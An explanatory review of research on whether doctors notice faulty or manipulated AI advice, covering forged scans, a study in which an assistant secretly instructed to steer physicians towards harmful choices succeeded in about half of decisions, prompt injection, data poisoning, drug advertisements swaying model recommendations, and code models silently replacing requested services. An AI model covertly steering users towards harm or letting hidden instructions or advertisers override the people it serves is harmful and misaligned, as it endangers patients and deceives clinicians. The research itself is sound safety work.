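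The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The improvement on added tumours is too large to be chance, but after the warning, the two types of alteration differed by only four judgements out of 15, which could easily be chance. The altered mammograms don't show the same pattern either. Before training, the five radiologists recognised an average of 46 per cent of the images with added cancer and 43 per cent of those with cancer removed. However, they were checking every image for forgery, and a mammogram is a flat picture with far less to search than a CT scan. The explanation may hold for radiologists who are making a diagnosis but not for those whose only task is to find fakes.

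Fakes are probably also harder to spot when they contain more of a real image. Radiologists who have been warned about wholly synthetic X-rays have a reason to check the bones, grain and symmetry, and a mistake in any of these can expose the fake. Much of this will look right if the forger started from a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues' results fit this idea: their radiologists caught 56.1 per cent of the wholly synthetic images but only 34.0 per cent of those based on a real one. A scan with one small alteration should be even harder to spot, although nobody has compared all three types in the same experiment.

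Learning to recognise signs of forgery helps radiologists only as long as forged images contain those signs. One radiologist in Mirsky and colleagues' study noticed a pattern that gave away several altered scans, but a forger who learned of it could try to remove it. The visibility of such signs can also depend on image size. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* (2021), an earlier test of synthetic scans, radiologists did no better than chance on very small images but sorted 71 per cent of larger chest X-rays correctly, because flaws became visible at that size. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, the larger images were harder to judge.

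Removing a tumour from a scan is also more dangerous than adding one. A patient with an added tumour will usually have more tests, and a biopsy or repeat scan may show that nothing is there. A patient whose tumour was removed from the image goes home, and the mistake may not be discovered until the cancer causes symptoms.

### When almost every scan is genuine

At least half of the images in most of these experiments were fake. In a hospital, nearly all of them are real, and this changes what a radiologist's suspicion is worth. The share of flagged images that are fake is

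**(s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

where s is sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all images that are fake.

Nobody knows the base rate in real hospitals, so suppose, purely hypothetically, that one image in 10,000 is fake. Suppose also that radiologists have a sensitivity and a specificity of 75 per cent, which means a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent. A million images would divide like this:

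| Hypothetical example | Flagged as fake | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Real | 249,975 | 749,925 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **250,050** | **749,950** | **1,000,000** |

The radiologists catch 75 of the 100 fakes, but they also flag a quarter of a million genuine images. A flag triples the odds that an image is fake, but only from about 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. For at least half of the flags to be right, the radiologists could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 13,000 genuine images.

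How often radiologists are right when they call an image fake depends heavily on how common fakes are. In Wang and colleagues' study, they were right 96 per cent of the time because 80 per cent of the images were fake. If only one image in 10,000 were fake, and their sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 6 in every 10,000 images they flagged would be fake. Wang and colleagues caution that a verdict of "synthetic" would be less reliable where fakes are rare.

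In practice, radiologists would stop flagging a quarter of their scans after a few dozen false alarms, and they would then miss more of the fakes. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that a radiologist who is likely to be mistaken may choose not to report a suspicion at all. Treating every scan as genuine is a sensible policy when forgery is this rare, just as it can be sensible to defer to an AI that is usually right. But it leaves the occasional victim unprotected, which is one reason several of these researchers recommend digital signatures or watermarks that let software check where an image came from.

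Suspicion is more useful when there is a specific reason for it. If one in ten X-rays supporting a certain type of insurance claim were fake (another hypothetical figure), a quarter of the images the same radiologists flagged would be fake. That could justify asking the hospital for the original scan or taking a new one, but not accusing anyone of fraud.

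## Whether clinicians notice an assistant that steers them towards harm

When an assistant steers a doctor towards a harmful decision, the scan, blood results and notes are all genuine, and only the assistant's account of them is misleading. The doctor can check the advice against the record and see that it doesn't fit. This ought to make steering easier to resist than a forged scan, which gives a radiologist false evidence about the patient.

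In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested whether physicians resist an assistant that steers them towards harm. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with severe brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies), and all the cases came from that field.

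### One model with two sets of instructions

Each physician made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI assistant. Without knowing it, every physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. The experimenters had instructed the model to steer the physician towards harmful options in the adversarial condition and towards correct options in the aligned condition. A consensus of experts determined which options counted as harmful or correct.

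The physician Brian Hudes gives the harmful-decision rates to one decimal place in a commentary, *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* The other figures come from the preprint.

| Outcome | Adversarial assistant | Aligned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| Correct decisions | 25% | 83% |
| Decisions that were neither | About 26% | About 15% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 190 of 225 | 21 of 225 |

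The percentages cover 2,485 decision points at which the assistant had a target. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 51.

Because both assistants ran on the same model, they had the same medical knowledge and fluency. Each physician used both, so the result can't come from one group of physicians being weaker than another.

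Like Qazi and colleagues' trial of faulty chatbot advice, the experiment had no condition without AI, so part of the 47-point gap in correct decisions may come from good advice helping clinicians. But it is hard to believe that specialists working alone would choose a harmful option in close to half of their decisions, so most of the gap must come from harmful advice misleading them.

Harmful decisions were not spread evenly among the physicians. The figures work out at about 11 targeted decisions per physician, or five or six with each assistant if the split was equal. If every physician had had a 49.4 per cent chance of making a harmful decision each time, about five of the 225 would have got through the adversarial cases without one, but 35 did. Some physicians may have been better at resisting, or some cases may have been easier. The decisions were also sequential, so a physician who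 kept to the right diagnosis early on may have found the later harmful treatments easy to refuse. Equally, a physician who accepted the wrong diagnosis may have gone on to accept the wrong treatment because it followed reasonably from that diagnosis.

### Noticing a bad answer and suspecting a motive

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

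The 49 who noticed "something unusual" had not necessarily detected the steering. They could have noticed an odd phrase or one surprising recommendation, and some doctors would presumably find something odd in a helpful assistant too. They may also have noticed it only after making the harmful decision. In any case, noticing something did not prevent every harmful choice, since all 49 had chosen a harmful option at least once.

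Researchers who study manipulation of the general public also separate these outcomes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with ordinary users, records whether people recognise a suspicious turn in a conversation and, separately, whether it changes their decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives led people into harmful financial and emotional decisions. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, medical expertise was not enough to prevent this, even in the experts' own field.

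Few doctors suspected a motive, probably because a harmful recommendation looks the same whether the model lacked knowledge or followed an instruction to mislead. Doctors know that chatbots make mistakes, so they can explain a bad recommendation as one. To suspect steering, they would have to notice that the errors all pointed towards harm, which is hard to do over half a dozen decisions.

The physicians also had no reason to suspect that the assistant was hostile. The radiologists who judged fake X-rays did much better once they knew that some of the images were synthetic. Physicians who knew that an assistant might be hostile would probably also notice more steering, but reject more good advice.

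A doctor who thinks the assistant has made a mistake will discard that answer and read the next one with an open mind, but one who suspects manipulation has reason to discard everything it has written, reopen earlier decisions and tell the hospital, which might protect other doctors' patients. On these figures, two physicians would have alerted a hospital that relied on them to report manipulation.

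### An intensive care ward with unsafe doses

A simulation in London seems to give the opposite result. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), then saw an AI recommendation on a screen and could revise the doses.

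The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to build some trust. The unsafe ones involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. At the end of each case, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

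| Response | Unsafe recommendations (76) | Safe recommendations (152) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or wanted a senior opinion | 92% | Not given |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92 per cent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who would have let the dose through and had asked for senior help. The paper assumes that a senior colleague would most likely have blocked the dose, which is plausible but untested. The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let 13 through, having asked for help in about seven of those.

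They also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations. These stops weren't necessarily mistakes, because a doctor may reasonably prefer a different dose, but they do mean that some of the resistance came from a general readiness to overrule the machine. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in this study, about one stop in 36 would block an unsafe dose.

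The doctors wanted a senior or second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57 per cent after an unsafe one and in 36 per cent after a safe one. Asking for help let them admit that they were unsure, an option that accept-or-reject experiments leave out.

Blocking the advice did not stop it from influencing the doctors. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe suggestions were much further from what the doctors had chosen, so the same relative influence produces a larger shift. Measured by the weight of advice, the influence of safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly. The doctors who shifted most after unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a colleague is available to give one.

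### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and the recordings from 19 of the 38 were usable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the doctors' gaze settled on each part of the room.

The doctors made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze holds still) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. They evidently noticed that something about the unsafe dose deserved a longer look. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each of the four kinds of explanation on the screen drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, but the study, with 19 doctors, was too small to rule out a real effect.

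The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors showed no outward sign of going back to the clinical sources to work out why the advice might be unsafe.

Not rereading the chart may not have been careless, because the doctors had just assessed the patient and chosen a dose, so they could compare the AI's number with their own from memory. If the two were wildly different, they didn't need to read the chart again. The same habit would be a poor defence against advice that sounds reasonable. A doctor steered towards a plausible but wrong diagnosis sees no alarming number, and the detail that contradicts the diagnosis may be in a part of the record they have already put aside.

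Inc. Russia cites a November 2026 survey by Doximity, a network for US doctors, in which two-thirds said they regularly and independently verify medical information from AI. A survey can't show what they check it against, or whether they check when an answer already looks right.

### Why one group resisted and the other did not

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the gap between them has several possible explanations.

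| | Steering experiment | Intensive care simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 225 physicians | 38 physicians |
| Setting | Written cases | Mock ward with mannequin and nurse |
| Form of the advice | Conversation | Recommended doses on a screen, with explanations |
| Faulty advice | Harmful options chosen by expert consensus | Extreme doses |
| Decisions | A sequence of diagnoses and treatments | One pair of doses per patient |
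| Main result | 49.4% harmful decisions | 17% of unsafe doses not stopped |

Much of the gap is probably due to **how extreme the advice was**. Festor and colleagues chose doses that most intensive care doctors would find inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of recommendations that doctors stopped. The experts who selected the harmful options in the steering experiment also had to find them clearly wrong. But an option that is clearly wrong to a panel that knows the answer can still look defensible to a doctor in the middle of a case, particularly when an assistant gives reasons for it.

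An experiment with less extreme advice suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a working AI system. On records from 6,928 patients with sepsis, its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions with the system's advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommendations.

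These physicians overcame a lot of poor advice that was not deliberately absurd. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations probably prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessments. They still missed the optimal treatment in more than four out of ten decisions. That is a much milder failure than choosing a harmful treatment, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those from the steering experiment.

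Conversation is the other strong candidate. A chatbot can answer a doctor's objection, supply another reason, or move on to the next decision as if the last one were settled, whereas a dose shown on a screen stays the same whatever the doctor thinks of it. Sivaraman and colleagues' result fits the idea that doctors cope better with a plain recommendation, which leaves the reasoning to them. However, leaving doctors more room to think does not automatically improve their decisions. Physicians in the same experiment who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9 per cent of the time.

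In one of the London simulation's two unsafe cases, after the doctor had decided whether to stop the recommendation, the nurse made up to three attempts to change their mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it, so doctors can evidently resist persuasion by itself. But the nurse was following a script, began only after the doctor had taken a position, and was defending an extreme dose. The adversarial assistant, by contrast, was part of the work while the physicians were still deciding.

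Researchers would have to give doctors the same harmful options with and without a conversation to separate the effect of conversation from that of the size of the error. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar comparison among the general public. In its nine studies of 10,101 people, some participants talked to an AI model about decisions in health, finance or public policy, and others read static information cards.

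**Familiarity with the task** explains little. The physicians in the steering experiment were working in their own field, neurocritical care. If anything, the task was less familiar to the doctors in London, because intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the dose. Knowing the normal range of vasopressor doses may still have helped the London doctors, because it lets them spot an abnormal dose at a glance. No such range exists for a chain of diagnostic reasoning.

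**Colleagues at hand** explain less than one might expect. The London doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses outright, requests for a senior opinion added only nine percentage points, and the nurse was arguing for the unsafe dose. Colleagues could matter much more in a real neurocritical care unit, where nurses, pharmacists and other doctors can stop a harmful plan before it reaches the patient. The steering experiment measured decisions on cases, so it can't show how many harmful decisions a team would have caught. A team might not catch most of them, because a doctor whom the assistant has persuaded can repeat its reasons to everyone else.

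The experimenters' procedure may also have helped the London doctors. They had to commit to their own dose before seeing the AI's, then say whether they would stop the recommendation, and both steps encourage doubt. They also knew that the system had done well on past records but had never been tested on patients as they arrived. A doctor using a chatbot on a busy shift has none of these prompts.

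The simulation is therefore good evidence that doctors will usually stop an obviously dangerous order, but an attacker would have no reason to use one. The simulation provides little evidence about whether doctors would notice plausible advice that steers them towards harm.

### Ways of manipulating the advice

Barrit and colleagues controlled the assistant's instructions themselves. In practice, an attacker would need a way to influence an assistant that doctors already use. Whoever runs it can change its instructions, so a dishonest supplier, an insider or an intruder with the same access could do what the experimenters did. An attacker could also influence the assistant without controlling it.

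In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data from which a model learns. Abtahi and colleagues (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) argue that current regulation and validation don't adequately address the security of health care AI. Subtle poisoning could go unnoticed for a long time, partly because privacy rules make it hard to compare results across patients.

Another is prompt injection, in which malicious text in the material a model reads changes how the model behaves. HealthManagement.org's *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* calls it a documented weakness of LLMs and warns that it could produce unsafe treatment recommendations. Prompt injection matters more as hospitals connect assistants to records, messages and the web, because the model then reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write.

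A false statement can mislead a model without containing any instruction. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes an experiment that tested models on real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. The researchers found that current safeguards don't reliably separate fact from fabrication when a false claim appears in familiar clinical language.

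Fabricated text can also reach doctors directly. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports a trial in which polished, AI-written summaries of research that never took place persuaded acute care physicians. The summaries looked like evidence, and a doctor who tried to check the source would be looking for a paper that doesn't exist.

Harmful advice can also arise without an attacker. Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, found that doctors also influence the model. A doctor who mentions a mistaken idea may get it back with supporting arguments, and could take this for independent agreement.

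Most of this research measures effects on models, which are only the first step towards effects on patients.

| Route | Effect on models | Effect on clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the assistant | Model steers towards harmful options | 49.4% harmful decisions, against 2.0% |
| Poisoned training data | Recognised risk, hard to detect | Not measured |
| Injected instructions | Documented weakness | Not measured |
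| False claims in clinical notes | Safeguards don't reliably catch them | Not measured |
| Fabricated research summaries | Not the subject of the trial | Physicians willing to act on them |
| Drug advertisements | Advertised drug chosen more often | Not measured |

Multiplying the success rate of an attack on a model by the 49.4 per cent from the steering experiment would not give the risk to patients. The adversarial assistant in that experiment pursued its targets through a series of decisions, whereas an injected instruction might produce one strange answer, which a doctor would dismiss.

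### Drug advertisements

Advertising is the mildest of these influences and perhaps the most likely, because it requires no break-in and companies already pay for it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai published a large test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the team gave physician-written cases to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models received each case with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before it. The patient details and treatment options were the same in both versions.

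The study covered 33 scenarios and 258,559 responses. When the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the advertised drug 35.0 per cent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 per cent of the time with it. The advertisement therefore shifted about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have gone to another drug. In four combinations of model and scenario, the advertised drug's share rose from zero to 100 per cent.

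The shifts behind this average differ widely between companies. Inc. Russia reports that in an earlier version of the study, the shift was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's. These figures come from particular models under test conditions, and none of the tests used a commercial chatbot's actual advertising system.

The advertisements did not clearly increase the models' recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. They mostly shifted recommendations among medically acceptable options, so the danger to any one patient is much smaller than from the steering in Barrit and colleagues' experiment. The shift could still cost patients money or lead a doctor to pass over a drug that suited a particular patient slightly better.

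The advertisement's influence is also nearly impossible for a doctor to spot, because the recommended drug will be listed in the guideline and nothing in the patient's record will contradict it. In a subset of written answers, only 29.9 per cent mentioned the advertisement. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) adds that answers recommending the advertised drug repeated 52.7 per cent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 per cent in other answers. A doctor could therefore mistake advertising copy for the model's own clinical reasoning.

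Omar and colleagues did not test whether the changed recommendations altered prescriptions, costs or patients' health. Such a study is feasible, since *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment with 179 physicians and 17,676 completed visits in which researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and then compared prescriptions.

### How likely steering is in practice

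Nobody knows how often people manipulate clinical AI assistants to give harmful advice today. The experiment with 225 physicians estimates only the chance of a harmful decision once a hostile assistant is in use. An attacker would need a motive and access, and few people want to harm patients through software. But a single compromised assistant could reach every doctor who uses it, and few of them would report anything wrong.

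Commercial steering has a more ordinary motive, but there is little evidence that it already happens in health care. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) searched for studies of commercial influence on the health answers consumers receive and found two, neither of which demonstrated systematic steering. The evidence from other fields is stronger. One study of code-writing models found that they systematically favored certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had asked for. Another found that models ranked products linked to their own developer about 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified.

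Small commercial nudges may therefore be a more common problem for most doctors than deliberate harm, though a less serious one. Individual doctors would find either hard to notice. If an advertised drug rose from 35 to 48 per cent of recommendations, the change would stand out in a hospital's prescribing figures. It would not stand out in a single case, and neither would a biased model's errors.

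## Whether clinical experience protects

Hospitals rely on senior doctors to catch junior doctors' mistakes. If senior doctors were equally good at catching an AI's mistakes, hospitals could prevent much of the harm from faulty advice by leaving the final decision to them.

"Experience" can mean years in practice, seniority, skill at a particular task or familiarity with AI, and a doctor can have a lot of one kind and little of another. A family doctor with 25 years in practice may be worse at reading a brain scan than a radiologist still in training. In the fake X-ray study described earlier, years of practice made no measurable difference to how well radiologists detected the fakes, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

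Researchers often don't distinguish experience or training from skill at a task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. Those studies usually defined experts by years of experience or level of training, neither of which directly measures how well someone does the task.

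### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

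The table combines their results with the groups' average experience reading mammograms, which comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Mammography experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
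| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got 5.5 of the 12 mammograms right on average, compared with 3.0 for the moderately experienced and 2.4 for the inexperienced. Experience seems to have helped, but even the best group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

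The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, which makes their deference understandable.

The size of the very experienced radiologists' advantage is uncertain because there were only five of them. Allowing for variation between readers, their true accuracy after wrong advice could plausibly be from about 34 to 57 per cent, against 17 to 33 per cent for the moderately experienced group. That second group had only 13 months of practice, so the experiment essentially compares two groups of beginners with a few veterans. It can't show when in a career any protection develops.

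The ten correct suggestions at the start probably built trust. A hospital might reasonably introduce new software similarly, by letting staff try it on cases it handles well. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a system its users trust is suddenly wrong on 30 per cent of cases. This is closer to a software fault or a hostile attack than to ordinary use.

A more serious problem is that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The drops in the table are differences in accuracy between two different sets of images, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The inexperienced radiologists might have misread many of those 12 on their own, so their low score may partly reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to resist the AI's suggestions.

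### Eardrums and a misleading ratio

A larger Swedish experiment did test participants without AI advice first. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or with fluid behind them. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses that the experimenters had supplied but attributed to an AI. Three of these diagnoses were wrong.

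Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent with the "AI", and every experience group gained 10 to 12 percentage points. On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41 to 25 per cent.

These results show that a study can overstate the effect of wrong advice if it doesn't also measure accuracy without AI. With AI, participants were 58 percentage points less accurate on the images with wrong advice than on the others (25 against 83 per cent), but without AI they were already 26 points less accurate on those images (41 against 67 per cent). If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest, that difficulty explains some of the drops that Dratsch and colleagues found.

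To compare experience groups, Hedman and colleagues calculated an automation-bias ratio. Their published counts reproduce the overall figure if the formula is

**ratio = right first answers lost after wrong advice ÷ right first answers kept after wrong advice**

Participants lost 174 right answers and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that they lost half. Dividing the ratio by itself plus one gives the over-reliance rate defined at the start, which is easier to interpret. Here the rate is 174 out of 322, or 54%.

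| Clinical experience | Automation-bias ratio | Over-reliance rate | Accuracy on the three images, without AI | Accuracy on the three images, with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 56% | 36% |

Incorrect suggestions misled even the most experienced doctors. Their ratio of 0.9 means that they gave up nearly half of their right answers after seeing wrong advice. Their accuracy on the three images fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did, because they had more right answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues wrongly write that these doctors were not misled, apparently because their ratio was below 1.

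The over-reliance rate falls steadily with experience, but only from 58 to 47 per cent. The most experienced group had about 57 right answers at risk and the students about 77, so the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The groups are also based on years of clinical work in general, and Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match experience with eardrums.

### What three professors rejected

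Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had three professors of otology (the medicine of the ear), five senior residents and five junior residents at a hospital in Seoul diagnose 100 ear images without AI. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the same images with a real AI model, which was right on 95 of them.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
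|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their first | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting the AI's answer | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors accepted the AI's answer least often and ended up less accurate than the senior residents, but the published counts suggest that their scepticism did little to lower their accuracy. They rejected the AI's answer 26 times. They were right in 11 of those cases, and the AI was right in 13 or 14.

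When the professors reread the images with AI support, they changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones. The study's counts imply that the AI had agreed with the correct answer in 13 or 14 of these cases. All 13 clinicians together corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so it can hardly have misled them. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart.

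That leaves 13 right answers that clinicians gave up after the AI contradicted them. Professors gave up only one or two and kept 11, while residents gave up 11 or 12 and kept about 20. On these figures, the professors were much better at keeping a right answer, with an over-reliance rate of roughly 8 to 15 per cent against more than 30 per cent for the residents. The professors' rate comes from a handful of decisions by three people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

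All the clinicians read the images alone, then read them with AI three months later. The residents were still in training and may have improved in that time, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. The clinicians also spent a median of only three seconds on each image, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well specialists perform when they have time to think.

### A large study that found no effect of experience

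The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. For each radiologist, they measured how much the AI reduced the average distance between the radiologist's estimates and the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

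With AI assistance, the half of radiologists who benefited most became more accurate by 0.47 points on average, while the other half became less accurate by 0.36 points. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to predict who would benefit. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09, so the three characteristics together did not identify who would benefit more.

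Radiologists' skill without AI didn't reliably predict how much AI helped them either, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that it did. If one of two equally skilled radiologists happens to do badly on the cases read without AI, that radiologist will probably do better on a second reading of them, with or without AI, and it will look as if the AI helped. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more typical ones.

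Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more. When they used separate cases, the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer significant. Any study that sorts clinicians by their unaided scores and then measures their improvement on the same cases could find the same false pattern.

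The AI's accuracy had a much clearer effect than the radiologists' backgrounds. The radiologists improved by 0.68 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80.

This study is larger and more careful than the ones that found a benefit of experience, but it measured something different. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts the AI's overall effect, not whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better. A clinician who is reluctant to follow AI will gain less from good advice and lose less from bad advice, and the two can cancel out. An invented example with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time shows how:

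| Invented example | Gain from good advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctor | 4 points | 6 points | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 points |
| Inexperienced doctor | 8 points | 42 points | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 42 = 3 points |

Experience wouldn't predict the net effect of AI here, even though the inexperienced doctor loses seven times as much as the experienced one when the AI is wrong. Yu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against using seniority to decide who should use AI, but weaker evidence that experience offers no protection against wrong advice.

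Jackson and colleagues' review fits this explanation. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted the AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful. Experts followed its recommendations less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear difference.

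Only two studies in the review directly support the idea that experts are better at resisting wrong advice. One is Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists accepted fewer of the wrong diagnoses than less specialised doctors. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, so it leaves out the mammography experiment and others that found the largest benefits of experience. Those results call for caution because small studies are more likely to produce very large effects by chance.

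There is even less evidence that familiarity with AI protects clinicians. It didn't predict the AI's effect in Yu and colleagues' study, and the few studies in the review that tested AI knowledge found that it either made no difference to performance or worsened it. In Qazi and colleagues' study, doctors trained in AI were still misled by a faulty chatbot.

### Good readers have more to lose

Older research on mammography suggests that wrong advice can impair skilled readers more than less skilled ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-examined a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original study had found that the software had no significant effect on average.

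Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without the software, using the formula

**discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled**

where "recalled" means that the reader asked for further tests. They also ranked each cancer by how many readers had missed it. For the 44 weaker readers, the software raised the detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six strongest readers, it lowered the detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

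With the software, the weaker readers detected about 32 more cancers in 1,980 readings, and the strongest readers detected about 13 fewer in 90. The software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly. A weak reader would probably have missed such a cancer anyway, so the missing mark made little difference. A strong reader might have found it alone, but could decide against it because the mark was missing. The experienced Swedish doctors lost more accuracy than the students for a similar reason.

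The evidence for harm to the best readers is fragile, however. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between strong and weak readers after seeing the data. They also ranked readers on the same mammograms used to measure the software's effect. Some of the top six may have been lucky when reading without the software, and would have done worse on a second reading even without it. Povyakalo and colleagues think regression to the mean didn't significantly affect their results, because the link between readers' overall ability and their detection of cancers was not statistically significant. But the p-value was 0.08, so this result is too weak to rule out regression to the mean.

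### When experience helps

Experience may protect clinicians when they can form a confident answer from the scan or notes alone, but much less when the wrong advice is plausible or the task is new to everyone. This would explain why some studies find a large benefit from experience and others find none.

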